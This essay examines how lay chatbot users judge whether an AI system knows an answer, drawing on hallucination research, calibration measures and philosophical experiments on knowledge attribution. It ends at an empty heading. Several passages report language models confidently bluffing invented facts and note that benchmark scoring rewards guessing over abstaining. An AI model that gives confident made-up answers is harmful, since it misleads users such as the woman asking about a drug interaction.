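# How Lay Users Decide Whether an AI System Knows Something

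## The judgment a user has to make, and how to tell whether it is a good one

Lay users of an AI system have no special training in how it works, and often know little about the subject of their question. They regularly have to decide whether to believe an answer they cannot check. Suppose a woman who has just started on blood pressure tablets asks a chatbot on a Sunday evening whether she can take ibuprofen with them. Within seconds she gets a well-organised reply that describes what the two drugs do to the kidneys and ends with a recommendation. She doesn't know enough to tell whether the description is true, and the pharmacy is shut until morning. She still has to choose whether to take the ibuprofen, go without it, or wait and ask.

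Many people are in her position. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information. Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% use them for at least one of eight health reasons, and 25% use them to work out what is causing a symptom. Of these health users, 95% called the information at least somewhat helpful. That measures satisfaction, and people who cannot check an answer may well find it helpful whether or not it is right.

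### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

Chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems that train on large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word of a passage, which makes it good at producing plausible text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why plausible text can be wrong even if every sentence in the training text is true. Spelling, grammar and politeness follow patterns that recur throughout the text, so the model learns them with few errors. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date is missing from the training text, the model can't work it out from the rest.

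They also prove that, in a simplified setting, a model fresh from the first stage of training should go wrong on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get those wrong. So the woman's answer reads smoothly because the model has learned best how such answers usually read, and it would read smoothly whether or not the model had learned the fact about ibuprofen.

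Later stages of training reduce these inventions without removing them. Kalai and colleagues argue that some remain partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help, as in a school exam with no penalty for errors. When asked what "PGGB" stands for, three popular chatbots each confidently gave a different wrong answer. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. An earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked for the first author's birthday and told to reply only if it knew, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, although the real date is in autumn.

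Some current systems bluff much less than that. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. As of December 2026, the best model on it, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. The test also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, to the questions it fails to get right. The lowest figure is 4%, for versions of Gemini 4. A confident reply is therefore better evidence from some systems than from others. The woman with the tablets probably does not know which sort she is using, and she cannot find out from one reply.

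### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A user who doubts an AI system's answer about drug interactions might be asking whether that answer is right, whether the system knows about drug interactions, or how reliable it is overall. People switch between these questions without noticing, partly because "it knows what it's talking about" can answer all three.

A system can be reliable in general and still give a wrong answer to a particular question. Reliability here means the share of a source's answers, on a given kind of question, that are right. Imagine a system that is right on 95 of every 100 everyday questions and on 60 of every 100 about drug interactions. Its owner could truthfully advertise the 95, but the relevant figure for the woman's choice is nearer to 60, and she can't tell from that figure whether the reply about ibuprofen is one of the 60 right answers or the 40 wrong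 ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) makes the same point about published test scores, which give broad guidance but do not inform users about single answers. Inferring a system's general reliability from a single answer is just as weak. A wrong reply about ibuprofen would be some evidence about the system's grasp of drugs, but rather little about its grasp of tenancy law.

Users have no direct way to settle any of the three, so they test the system informally. They ask it a few questions they already know the answers to, and notice whether its replies are detailed or hedged. They ask "are you sure?", repeat the question, or take it to another chatbot. They also remember how the system has done before. People size each other up in these ways too, and they carry the habit over to AI. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* explains that psychologists call people's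 beliefs about how a system works and what it can do a "theory of machine", by analogy with the "theory of mind" people apply to each other. A check that works on people may not work on a language model, so each check has to be tested separately, which requires a standard for what a good judgment is.

### Believing and accepting

It helps to separate what the user believes from what she does about it. Her belief can be expressed as a probability, such as an 80% chance that the answer is right. Over many answers, these ratings can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely her ratings match how often the answers are right. Discrimination is her ability to rate right answers higher than wrong ones, whatever her average rating. Researchers who study people's confidence in their own answers make much the same distinction. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, for instance, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues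 (2025) contrast "metacognitive bias", which is long-run over- or underconfidence, with "metacognitive sensitivity", which is discrimination.

Overreliance means accepting wrong answers from a system, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Both depend on whether the answer turns out to be right, so even a sensible user will show some of each. For example, a user who accepts answers that are 90% likely to be right will accept a wrong one about one time in ten.

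How sure a user should be before accepting an answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose she gains one unit by acting on a right answer, loses L units by acting on a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by doing nothing. Accepting the answer is then better on average than doing nothing only if the probability that it is right exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain, 75% when the loss is three times the gain, and 90% when it is nine times the gain. Kalai and colleagues use this rule to say when a model should answer and when it should abstain, and it applies equally well to the user's choice.

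In everyday talk, people mix up how likely they think an answer is to be true with how sure they need to be before acting on it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. One respondent reported trusting its information 100% where a mistake would be acceptable, but about 70 to 80% where the information had to be correct. Taken literally, this means an answer becomes less likely to be true because a mistake would matter more. Presumably the respondent meant that they need to be surer when the stakes are higher, which is reasonable. But a survey question about "trust" measures both, so a change in the response could come from either.

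### Ten answers, two users

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right, but Anna and Ben don't know which six. Anna rates every answer as 80% likely to be right. Ben rates each of the six right answers as 70% likely to be right and each of the four wrong ones as 45% likely.

The simplest measure is the mean judged probability minus the share of answers that were right. Anna's mean is 80% and the share right is 60%, so she is 20 points too high. Ben's mean is (6 × 70 + 4 × 45)/10 = 60%, which equals the share right.

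A mean of this kind can hide errors that cancel, so researchers often use the binned calibration error, usually called "expected calibration error". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Researchers group the answers by the rating they received, take the absolute difference between the mean rating and the share right in each group, and average these gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. All of Anna's answers fall into one group, with a gap of 20 points, so her error is 20. Ben's fall into two. He rated six answers at 70% and all of them were right, a gap of 30. He rated four at 45% and none were right, a gap of 45. His error is the weighted average, 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 45 = 36 points. By this measure Ben is worse calibrated than Anna. His average is perfect only because he rated the right answers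 too low and the wrong ones too high, and these errors cancel.

A measure of discrimination should depend only on the order of the ratings. One such measure, the "area under the curve" (AUC), considers every pair of one right and one wrong answer and is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Ben rates the right answer higher in all 24, so he scores 1. Anna's pairs are all ties, so she scores 0.5, which is also the average score for random ratings. Adding 10 points to every rating doesn't change the score, because the order stays the same.

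| Measure | Anna (80% for all) | Ben (70% if right, 45% if wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating minus share right | +20 points | 0 points |
| Binned calibration error | 20 points | 36 points |
| Chance that a right answer is rated above a wrong one | 0.5 | 1 |

Ben is an artificial case. Real users come much closer to Anna on the last row, and in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues they fell well short of the models' own internal confidence. Ten answers are also far too few for real measurement. Participants in those experiments each rated 40 answers, which was still so little data that the researchers computed the binned error for groups instead of individuals.

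### Why discrimination matters more for choosing

If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Anna accepts all ten answers, including four wrong ones, while Ben accepts only the six right ones.

Correcting Anna's average rating won't show her which answers to keep. If she learns that she runs 20 points too high and lowers every rating to 60%, both of her calibration scores become perfect, but she still accepts all ten answers. If the stakes then rise and the bar moves to 75%, she rejects all ten, which replaces four cases of overreliance with six of underreliance. Ben's fault is much easier to fix, because someone only has to tell him that the answers he rates at 70% turn out right and the ones he rates at 45% turn out wrong. Li and Steyvers say something similar about the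 confidence scores that AI systems attach to their own output. Developers can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, whereas poor discrimination typically requires changes to the model's design or training.

The advantage grows when users can consult another source. Suppose Anna and Ben can each take four of the ten questions to a pharmacist who is right nine times out of ten. Ben takes the four he doubts and can expect 6 + 3.6 = 9.6 right answers. Anna has no reason to pick one question over another. If she picks four at random, she can expect 3.6 right answers among the six she keeps and another 3.6 from the pharmacist, for a total of 7.2.

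Li and Steyvers show that better discrimination can make up for lower accuracy when an AI system reports its confidence along with its advice. Their formula covers a person who takes the advice when the reported confidence is high enough and otherwise uses their own judgment. A person who is right 60% of the time alone would be right about 81% of the time with a system that is 70% accurate and whose confidence separates its right and wrong answers well (an AUC of 0.92). With a system that is 75% accurate but whose confidence separates them poorly (0.64), the same person would be right only about 75% of the time. In an experiment they ran, 110 people judged which colour of moving dot was most common, with advice from an AI, and they decided better when the AI's confidence discriminated better. Judging dots is very different from judging whether two drugs interact, and the formula optimistically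 assumes that people know exactly how good their own judgment is. I expect the benefit to be smaller outside the laboratory, but still there.

Li and Steyvers note that discrimination between right and wrong answers adds nothing when a user has no better alternative to the system's answer. Someone who would otherwise be guessing does best to take the advice every time. This situation is rarer than it sounds, because a person can usually wait, ask someone else or do nothing, as the woman with the tablets can.

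The other limit is that where the bar falls still depends on calibration. With the bar at 75%, Ben currently rejects every answer, including the six he correctly sensed were better. To learn how often the answers he rates at 70% are correct, he needs ground-truth feedback, which means being told the correct answer after he decides. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people came to rely on an accurate assistant more than on an inaccurate one only when they received such feedback, and it notes that this feedback may not be available in many domains. Experience is a poor substitute. If the woman takes the ibuprofen and feels fine on Monday, she has learned very little about whether the answer was right.

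## What ordinary people mean when they say that a person, a company or a machine knows

The woman with the blood pressure tablets may decide that the chatbot knows about drugs. If she says so to her sister, her sister could easily take her to mean that it usually gets questions about drugs right. Most philosophers who study knowledge would understand it in much the same way. Their standard view, reliabilism, is that a belief is knowledge only if it comes from an ability or process that produces mostly true beliefs. Turri's *A New Paradigm for Epistemology* lists more than twenty philosophers who hold this view and two who reject it.

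Several reliabilists say their theory only spells out what ordinary people already mean by "know". If they are right, a user who sincerely says "it knows this" is vouching for the system's accuracy. Otherwise, she may mean something quite different, and listeners should be careful about relying on what she says. The disagreement is partly about how people use the word, so experiments can help to settle it.

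### Testing a concept with a short story

Most people use the word "knows" well without being able to define it, so asking for a definition wouldn't help much. Researchers instead write a vignette, a story of a few sentences about someone who comes to believe something. They prepare several versions that differ in one detail, give each participant one version at random, and ask whether the person in the story knows it. If the answers differ between versions, that detail matters to how people use the word.

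In the best-known argument for reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman observed in 1979 that perception, introspection, memory and good reasoning give us knowledge, while wishful thinking, hunches, guesswork and confused reasoning don't. Only the first group seems reliable, so Goldman proposed that knowledge requires reliability. Turri replies that the groups also differ in another way, because perception and memory are abilities to detect or retain truths and guesswork isn't. To find out which difference people care about, a researcher needs a story about someone who has such an ability but usually goes wrong when using it.

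### Alvin's eyesight

Turri ran nine experiments of this kind, with 1,262 participants in all. In the first, 113 people read about Alvin, who wants to understand how his vision works. He and a team of cognitive scientists develop computerised tests of how well he detects things by sight. He takes the tests, reads the printed results and accepts them. In one version the main finding is that about 10% of his visual beliefs are true, and in another it is 90%. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that Alvin knows this figure, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree").

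Alvin learns the figure by reading it, so he relies on the same eyesight that the figure describes. If his eyesight is wrong nine times out of ten, a reliabilist should say that he doesn't know the result, even though he happens to have it right.

Participants tended to agree that Alvin knew, even when his eyesight was unreliable. Their average rating was 4.86 when his eyesight was right 10% of the time and 5.27 when it was right 90% of the time. A comparison group read the 10% version but rated the false statement that Alvin knows the figure to be 75%, and their average was 2.07. Turri had reasoned that if people cared about reliability, the 10% and 90% groups should differ by at least one point, the distance between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree". The actual difference was 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.93. The interval narrowly excludes a one-point difference,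 but a smaller effect remains quite possible.

There were other reasons for doubt. The scientists might have made Alvin seem more authoritative than he was, or participants might have assumed that the scientists read him the results. Some participants may not have understood how bad his eyesight was. So in the second experiment Turri removed the scientists and told participants whether the test results were accurate. He also asked them to choose between "knows" and "only thinks", because this wording seems to discourage people from using "knows" to mean "is right".

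When the results were accurate, 75% of participants said that the 10% Alvin knew them, and 87% said so of the 90% Alvin. The participants who said the 10% Alvin knew the results had understood that he was nearly always wrong. They rated the statement "Most of Alvin's visual beliefs are true" at an average of 2.48 out of 6, and their most common response was "strongly disagree".

Three more experiments changed what Alvin relied on. In the third experiment, the tests measured the beliefs he forms by reading, since a reader might think that detecting objects and reading are separate skills. In the fourth, he has a "very unreliable" or "very reliable" memory, and stops at the dry cleaner's after his wife has told him that morning whether to go. In the fifth, he tries to remember a friend's directions to a pharmacy.

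| What Alvin relies on | Unreliable, but right | Reliable and right | Unreliable and wrong | Reliable, but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyesight | 75% | 87% | 13% | 39% |
| Reading | 74% | 74% | 17% | 23% |
| Memory of an errand | 86% | 88% | 6% | 14% |
| Memory of directions | 77% | 80% | 13% | 7% |

The figures are the share of participants who said that Alvin knows. Their answers depended far more on whether he was right than on how reliable he was. When he was right, none of the differences between the reliable and the unreliable Alvin was statistically significant, but each group had only about 30 people, and the reliable Alvin never did worse. In the four experiments combined, 83% said the reliable Alvin knew when he was right, and 78% said the unreliable one did. People may well give reliability a little weight.

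The 39% in the top row is odd because it means a good record led some people to say Alvin knew something false. The result didn't recur in the later experiments, and Turri suspects it was an anomaly.

### Ability, luck and the next answer

If reliability hardly matters, something else must separate knowing from just being right. Participants in Turri's sixth experiment read a story in which scientists flash words on a screen for 120 milliseconds. Nearly everyone has to guess, and fewer than 1% of their answers are right. Carolyn has a rare ability to read such words, and gets either 30% or 90% of them right, depending on the version of the story. Today the word is "corn", and she says "corn". Some participants read that she used her ability, and others that she just guessed.

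When Carolyn's record was only 30%, about 80% of participants said that she knew the word if she had used her ability, and about 25% said so if she had guessed. She gave the same right answer in both versions. Raising her record to 90% made no significant difference to either result.

In the seventh experiment, participants read only about the 30% Carolyn and also said why they thought she had got the word right. The odds of saying that she knew were about 38 times as high among those who credited her ability as among those who credited good luck. A further group read only that she had got it right, without learning whether she had guessed. They answered almost exactly like the people who read that she had used her ability. Turri concludes that when someone is right and has a relevant ability, people assume by default that the ability produced the right answer. A chatbot that has visibly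 got something right would presumably benefit from the same assumption, as long as people think it has some ability in the area.

Turri uses these results to build a theory called abilism, which says that knowledge is true belief that comes from a cognitive ability, even if that ability fails more often than it succeeds. Similarly, ice hockey players miss with about nine shots in ten, but a goal can still be a display of skill. The theory also fits with *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), which reports that people in four cultures with very different languages sometimes deny that a person knows something even when the person's belief is true and justified. In a standard example, someone reads the time from a clock and has a decent reason to believe it, but is right only by luck because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

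Turri's last two experiments matter most for anyone who wants to use such judgments as a guide to accuracy. Turri asked participants what would have happened if the screen had shown a different word. They thought the 90% Carolyn considerably more likely than the 30% Carolyn to read the other word correctly, with averages of 4.97 and 3.76 on a six-point scale when she was using her ability. So they had noticed her record and used it to predict her performance, but they didn't use it much when deciding whether she knew.

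### Where reliability may still count

Dixon, in *Reliable Knowledge*, rejects Turri's theory and argues that knowledge must be reliable. Part of the argument concerns Gregory House, a television doctor who gets several diagnoses wrong in nearly every episode before he arrives at the right one. Turri holds that House then knows what the patient has, although most of his diagnoses are wrong. Dixon replies that House's talent is thinking of diagnoses worth testing. On this view, the right diagnosis is at first a good hypothesis, and House doesn't know it is right until a reliable test confirms it or the treatment works.

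Dixon offers two further cases. Without her glasses, Jessica is legally blind but can identify 25% of pictures, compared with 5% for other people with her eyesight. Shown a basketball, she sees an orange blur. She guesses an orange, then the sun, then a piece of Lego, getting a clue after each wrong guess, before she says it is a basketball. Ashley, a singer, can name a single piano note correctly almost half the time and is never more than a semitone out. She hears a D flat and correctly identifies it. Dixon concludes that neither of them knows the answer until someone confirms it, and that in Ashley's case only her unreliability can explain why.

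Jessica's numbers are very close to those of the 30% Carolyn, whom most of Turri's participants credited with knowledge. Dixon relies on intuition to conclude that Jessica doesn't know, and ordinary participants might not share that intuition. But the cases differ in a way that could matter, because Carolyn sees the word while Jessica works her answer out from clues. Turri acknowledges that all of his stories concern perception or memory, and that people may apply a stricter standard to knowledge that comes from reasoning. If they do, Dixon's verdict and those of Turri's participants could both accurately reflect how people think. It would then matter whether users think a chatbot remembered its reply about two drugs or worked it out, and these experiments can't show which.

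Another challenge comes from a talk abstract by David Rose of Washington University in St. Louis, which describes results from a much larger sample of nearly 6,000 people at 23 sites around the world. They spoke 16 languages, whereas nearly all of Turri's participants were native English speakers. Rose argues that reliability is not enough for knowledge but may be necessary for it, and that this is part of how people everywhere think about knowing. Rose's targets include the "fake barn" case, in which a man looks at a real barn in an area full of barn fronts that would have fooled him. Philosophers long took it as obvious that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn, but in recent experiments most people have said that he does.

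Rose's evidence could overturn Turri's conclusion about ordinary thought. However, the abstract gives neither the stories nor the percentages, so readers can't tell from it how much difference reliability makes. Only a large difference would conflict with Turri's results, because the pooled figures for Alvin are already compatible with a small one.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* compares two kinds of question across 17 populations in 11 countries. Participants either learn how much evidence a character has and say whether she knows, or say how much evidence she would need to collect before she knew. Raising the stakes made no detectable difference to whether participants said she knew, but it did increase the amount of evidence they wanted her to collect. The paper concludes that people's beliefs about when to credit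 someone with knowledge differ from what they do in practice. Turri's participants were judging characters whose evidence was already fixed. The woman with the tablets is still deciding whether to check further, so she may be stricter than they were.

### Knowing from statistics alone

People often deny that someone can know something from the odds alone, however strong the odds are. For example, most people say that someone holding a lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning doesn't know it will lose. Turri (2016), in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, reviews several studies of such stories, in which about 70% to 90% of participants typically denied knowledge.

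People evidently accept that someone can know something despite a small chance of error, if the evidence is of the right sort. The chance that the ticket might win therefore doesn't explain by itself why most people deny that a holder who has only the odds knows it lost. One of the studies tested this by adding a version in which the holder hears a newscaster read out the winning numbers, with a one in ten million chance of misreading them. About nine in ten participants in each version agreed that the ticket might still be a winner, but 66% said that the holder knew it had lost after hearing the newscaster, compared with 20% when the holder had only the odds.

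Turri proposes that people distinguish general statistics from information about the particular case. In a study by the psychologist Gary Wells, mock jurors considered a case in which nobody saw which bus ran over a dog. Some learned that 80% of the buses in town belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Others learned that an attendant had logged the bus as blue shortly before the accident, and that such entries were right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a Blue bus was responsible at 80%, but only the jurors with the log entry tended to hold the company liable. In a later study, about a taxi that had destroyed a rose garden, people were also less willing to say that the jurors *knew* whose taxi it was when the evidence was general statistics.

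In a new experiment with 209 participants, Turri applied this to lottery tickets and, for comparison, a French beret. Janice wants to know whether her ticket is a loser, or whether her beret contains a certain fibre. In some versions, she learns that 99% of all tickets lose, or that 99% of all berets contain the fibre. In others, an analysis of her own ticket or beret shows a 99% chance that it loses or contains the fibre. Participants used a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, to rate the statement that she knows.

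| | Statistic about all such items | Analysis of her own item |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | 3.24 | 4.62 |
| Beret | 4.75 | 5.55 |

The general statistic lowered the ratings for both items, but it led people to deny knowledge outright only for the ticket. So they don't have a blanket rule against knowing from statistics. Turri suspects that lotteries also remind people of the stock phrase "you never know", making them even more reluctant to say that someone knows.

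Participants in this experiment were also closer to a chatbot user's position than those in the Alvin and Carolyn studies, who could tell from the story whether the belief was true. Turri points out that people rarely have such privileged information in ordinary life, so he let participants decide for themselves whether the ticket was a loser. Their judgments of whether it was a loser and whether Janice should say so together accounted for about 61% of the variation in their knowledge ratings. Their estimates of how likely it was to be a loser explained none of the remaining variation. That last result is weaker than it sounds, because nearly everyone gave a figure close to 99%, which left too little variation in the estimates to predict much.

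A chatbot's published accuracy is a statistic about all its answers, like the 99% for all tickets. If the pattern carries over, a user who knows only that a system gets 95% of medical questions right may hesitate to say that it knows the answer to hers. She may be more willing to say so after reading a detailed reply about her own tablets, which feels like information about her particular case but may not be. That would be a mistake if the detail is no evidence of accuracy.

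### A robot that knew

All of these stories are about people. Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether "knows" works the same way for machines in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. They gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that makes its own decisions. The story then adds either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this". It ends with a dry season in which many people fall seriously ill, or a rainy one in which nobody does.

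On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted. In a draft of the paper, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would be most hesitant to say the robot knew. The ratings did not differ significantly overall between the employee, the company and the robot.

Participants might have said that the robot knew something only in the loose way that people say a car "wants" to change lanes when its indicator comes on, without believing that it has desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining things the "intentional stance". To test this, Stuart and Kneer showed participants four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Participants who meant "knew" only loosely could have agreed less with the plain "knew"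 than with one of the more cautious statements. They did not do this for the robot any more than for the employee or the company.

Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows, but their test only suggests this and doesn't prove it. Participants rated each statement separately, so someone using "knew" loosely could agree with both "knew" and "had information". Attributing knowledge also needn't involve attributing a mind. Stuart and Kneer cite research by Jaime Banks in which roughly 60% of participants, when asked directly, said that a particular robot did not have a mind.

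The one exception to the general pattern was that when Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants credited the robot with less knowledge than the employee. This difference did not appear when nobody fell ill. Participants also blamed the robot less when harm followed. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real damage people want to hold a human responsible, so they play down what the machine knew. Their explanation is attractive, but the finding about knowledge needs to be replicated, because it rests on a single comparison (p = .027) and the overall test for a combined effect of agent and outcome was not significant.

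The main limit of this experiment is that participants read in the story that Jarvis knew, so those who agreed were partly just showing that they had read it. Stuart and Kneer treat the large gap between the "knows" and "does not know" versions as a check that participants had taken the story in. The experiment therefore shows that people will accept the statement that a robot knows something, but it can't show when they would reach that conclusion themselves. Participants never saw the robot answer a question.

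In a companion study, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 people that the robot Jarvis was aware of a 20% probability that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and varied its other abilities. The simplest Jarvis worked with concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not with ones such as "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced version had all of these concepts, could converse, and could form and test hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions.

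Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, even though the story described all three robots as aware of the probability. So they didn't simply repeat what the story told them. The emotions made no difference. Kneer and Stuart think the ability to understand other minds explains the result, but the more advanced robot gained that ability together with the concepts of pollution and health. People may simply be unwilling to say that a machine knows about a health risk if it has no concept of health.

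People would probably place a chatbot with the more advanced robots, because it talks fluently about pollution and health. They would be judging what sort of thing it can think about, which leaves open how often it is right. Both experiments also date from 2021, before chatbots were in everyday use, and both describe a harmful act. If an act breaks a norm, people are generally more willing to say that whoever did it knew what would happen. Zaręba, Paprzycka-Hausman and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect*, combined the research on this tendency and found it robust, though its size varied widely. A question about ibuprofen involves no wrongdoing, so the ratings for Jarvis may be higher than those a chatbot would get for an ordinary answer.

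### Whose knowledge a company's knowledge is

The company in the Jarvis story received much the same knowledge ratings as the employee. "The company knew" could mean that the company itself knew, or it could be shorthand for "the people in it knew." According to Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, philosophers in this debate agree that groups can know things but disagree about whether a group's knowledge comes down to what its members know. Kallestrup thinks it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't.

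The experiments on what ordinary people mean by such words began with intention. Joshua Knobe found that people say someone brought about a harmful side effect intentionally, but not a helpful one, even if the person cared about neither. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, repeated the experiment with a company board that approves a profitable programme and says it doesn't care about the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 97% of participants said the board had done this intentionally, compared with 21% when the programme helped the environment.

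Participants might have been thinking of the individual board members, so Michael and Szigeti wrote a version in which every member personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the board went ahead in the interests of the company and its shareholders. When the programme harmed the environment, 76% said that the board had harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment, 23% said that the board had helped it intentionally. Michael and Szigeti take this as evidence that people attribute intentions to the group itself.

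*The Group Knobe Effect revisited* replicates two of these experiments and finds the same asymmetry when people judge what a group knew and what it believed. But it disputes the claim that most people have the group itself in mind. It interprets both sets of data as showing that some do, while many others are thinking of the members. The drop from 97% to 76% fits this interpretation, since about a fifth fewer people saw an intention once no individual member had it. The two versions differed in participants and wording, so the drop is only a rough guide.

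Statements about chatbots could be ambiguous in a similar way. One user who says that a chatbot knows about drug interactions may be crediting it with an ability, while another who says the same thing may only mean that it has passed on information from people who knew.

### What the sister learns from "it knows"

Turri's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a listener can learn about a source's reliability from hearing that the source "knows" something. Suppose the sister thinks a source is equally likely to be like the reliable Alvin or the unreliable one. She already knows that he got an answer right, and now someone who has read his story tells her that he knew it. Participants said this of the reliable Alvin 83% of the time and of the unreliable one 78% of the time. The chance that he is the reliable one therefore rises from 50% to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.78), or about 52%.

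She would have learned far more from the fact that he got the answer right. If the reliable source is right 90% of the time and the unreliable one 10%, a single right answer raises the chance that he is the reliable one from 50% to 90%. Real systems seldom differ that much, so she learns much less from one right answer from a chatbot, but its correctness is still the informative part.

The woman with the tablets hasn't checked the chatbot's answer about ibuprofen, so she has to decide for herself whether it is true. Participants in the lottery experiment had to do the same, and their knowledge ratings largely followed what they thought was true and appropriate to say. When she says that the chatbot knows, she is probably expressing her belief that its answer is right and her assumption that some ability produced it. She may be sincere about both, but the system could still be wrong about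 drug interactions 40% of the time.

Her sister would do better to ask how likely the chatbot is to get another question of this kind right. When Turri asked people that about Carolyn, they took her record into account, but Turri had told them what it was.

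## Judging a person from a few answers

Outside Turri's stories, people rarely see someone's track record, so they have to estimate it from the little they have heard that person say, and they do this rather well. A user who tries out a chatbot with a few questions is using a method that works on people because of how people learn.

### Why one rare fact is good evidence

Human knowledge is nested, meaning that people who know rare facts usually know the common ones too. For example, few people know that Ceres is the largest object in the asteroid belt, and most of those who do also know that the Moon is Earth's only natural satellite, as nearly everyone does. Dubourg, Dheilly and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Nested Structure of Knowledge to Infer What Others Know*, take the idea from ecology, where a habitat with rare species usually has the common ones as well, and a habitat with few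 species usually has only common ones.

People seldom learn obscure facts about a subject without also learning the well-known ones, even when the obscure facts are no harder to understand. For example, someone could easily learn the height of Rakaposhi, the world's 26th-highest mountain, without learning the height of Everest. Dubourg and colleagues suggest several reasons why this rarely happens. Some rare knowledge builds on common knowledge, as differential geometry builds on calculus. Textbooks and famous works lead most learners through the same material first. Gaps in the basics can also be embarrassing, as for an English professor who studies living authors but has never read Shakespeare.

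To see how much a single answer can reveal, suppose that half the guests at a party know a lot about astronomy and half know little. A well-informed guest answers a rare question correctly 60% of the time and a common one 95% of the time. A poorly informed guest answers the rare question correctly 5% of the time and the common one 60% of the time. Before a guest has answered anything, there is a 50% chance that he is well informed and about a 78% chance that he will get the common question right, which is the average of 95% and 60%.

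Now he gets the rare question right. Among 100 well-informed and 100 poorly informed guests, 60 of the first group and 5 of the second would get it right, so the chance that he is well informed is 60/65, or about 92%. His chance of getting the common question right also rises to about 92%, since 0.92 × 95 + 0.08 × 60 ≈ 92. The same method gives the other three cases.

| What the stranger did | Chance that he is well informed | Expected success on the other question |
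|---|---|---|
| Got the rare question right | 92% | 92% (was 78%) |
| Got the rare question wrong | 30% | 70% (was 78%) |
| Got the common question right | 61% | 39% (was 33%) |
| Got the common question wrong | 11% | 11% (was 33%) |

A right answer to the common question is only weak evidence that the stranger is well informed, because most poorly informed guests get it right too, but a wrong answer is strong evidence that he is poorly informed, because few well-informed guests miss it. A listener who could ask only one question would do better here with the rare one. If she called the stranger well informed when he got it right and poorly informed when he didn't, she would be correct 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% if she used the common question.

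### How well people judge a stranger

Dubourg and colleagues tested 848 US adults on superheroes, American history or astronomy, with 15 questions on each theme. Each participant read that a stranger had answered one of the questions correctly, and estimated how many people in 100 would get it right. The participant then predicted whether the stranger had also answered each of the other 14 correctly. After doing this for five strangers, participants answered all 15 questions themselves.

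The strangers were fictional, so the right estimate was the average score of the real participants who had got the same question right. About 49% of participants came within two points of it on the 15-point scale, compared with 23% expected by chance. The 30% of participants who knew least about their theme did almost as well (46%), even though those whose theme was American history could answer only one of the 15 questions on average.

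When the researchers averaged the estimates for each question, the averages had a correlation of 0.86 with actual scores, and 0.75 for the least knowledgeable group. These figures overstate how accurate individuals were, because averaging cancels out individual mistakes. About half of the participants were off by more than two points. Predicting a real stranger's score would be harder, because real people also vary around the average.

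To make such judgments, people have to know which facts few people know. They are good at this too, at least as a group. In a reanalysis reported in *Who knows what?* (Mercier, Morin and colleagues, 2026), participants' average estimates of question difficulty had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual difficulty. Their main error was thinking the easiest questions were even easier than they were, which could lead them to judge too harshly someone who missed one.

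Nobody has yet shown how people manage this without knowing the answers. Dubourg and colleagues suspect that people judge a question's difficulty by how familiar its words are, so a question about Batman seems easier than one about Aquaman. People may also use themselves as a starting point. In an image classification experiment, *Differentiating mental models of self and others* (2023) found that participants first predicted another person's performance much as they predicted their own, and separated the two as they learned more about that person. Neither method would help someone who had never come across the subject. Dubourg and colleagues accept that the skill must have a limit, since even their weakest participants had presumably heard of superheroes.

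### A model of the judgment

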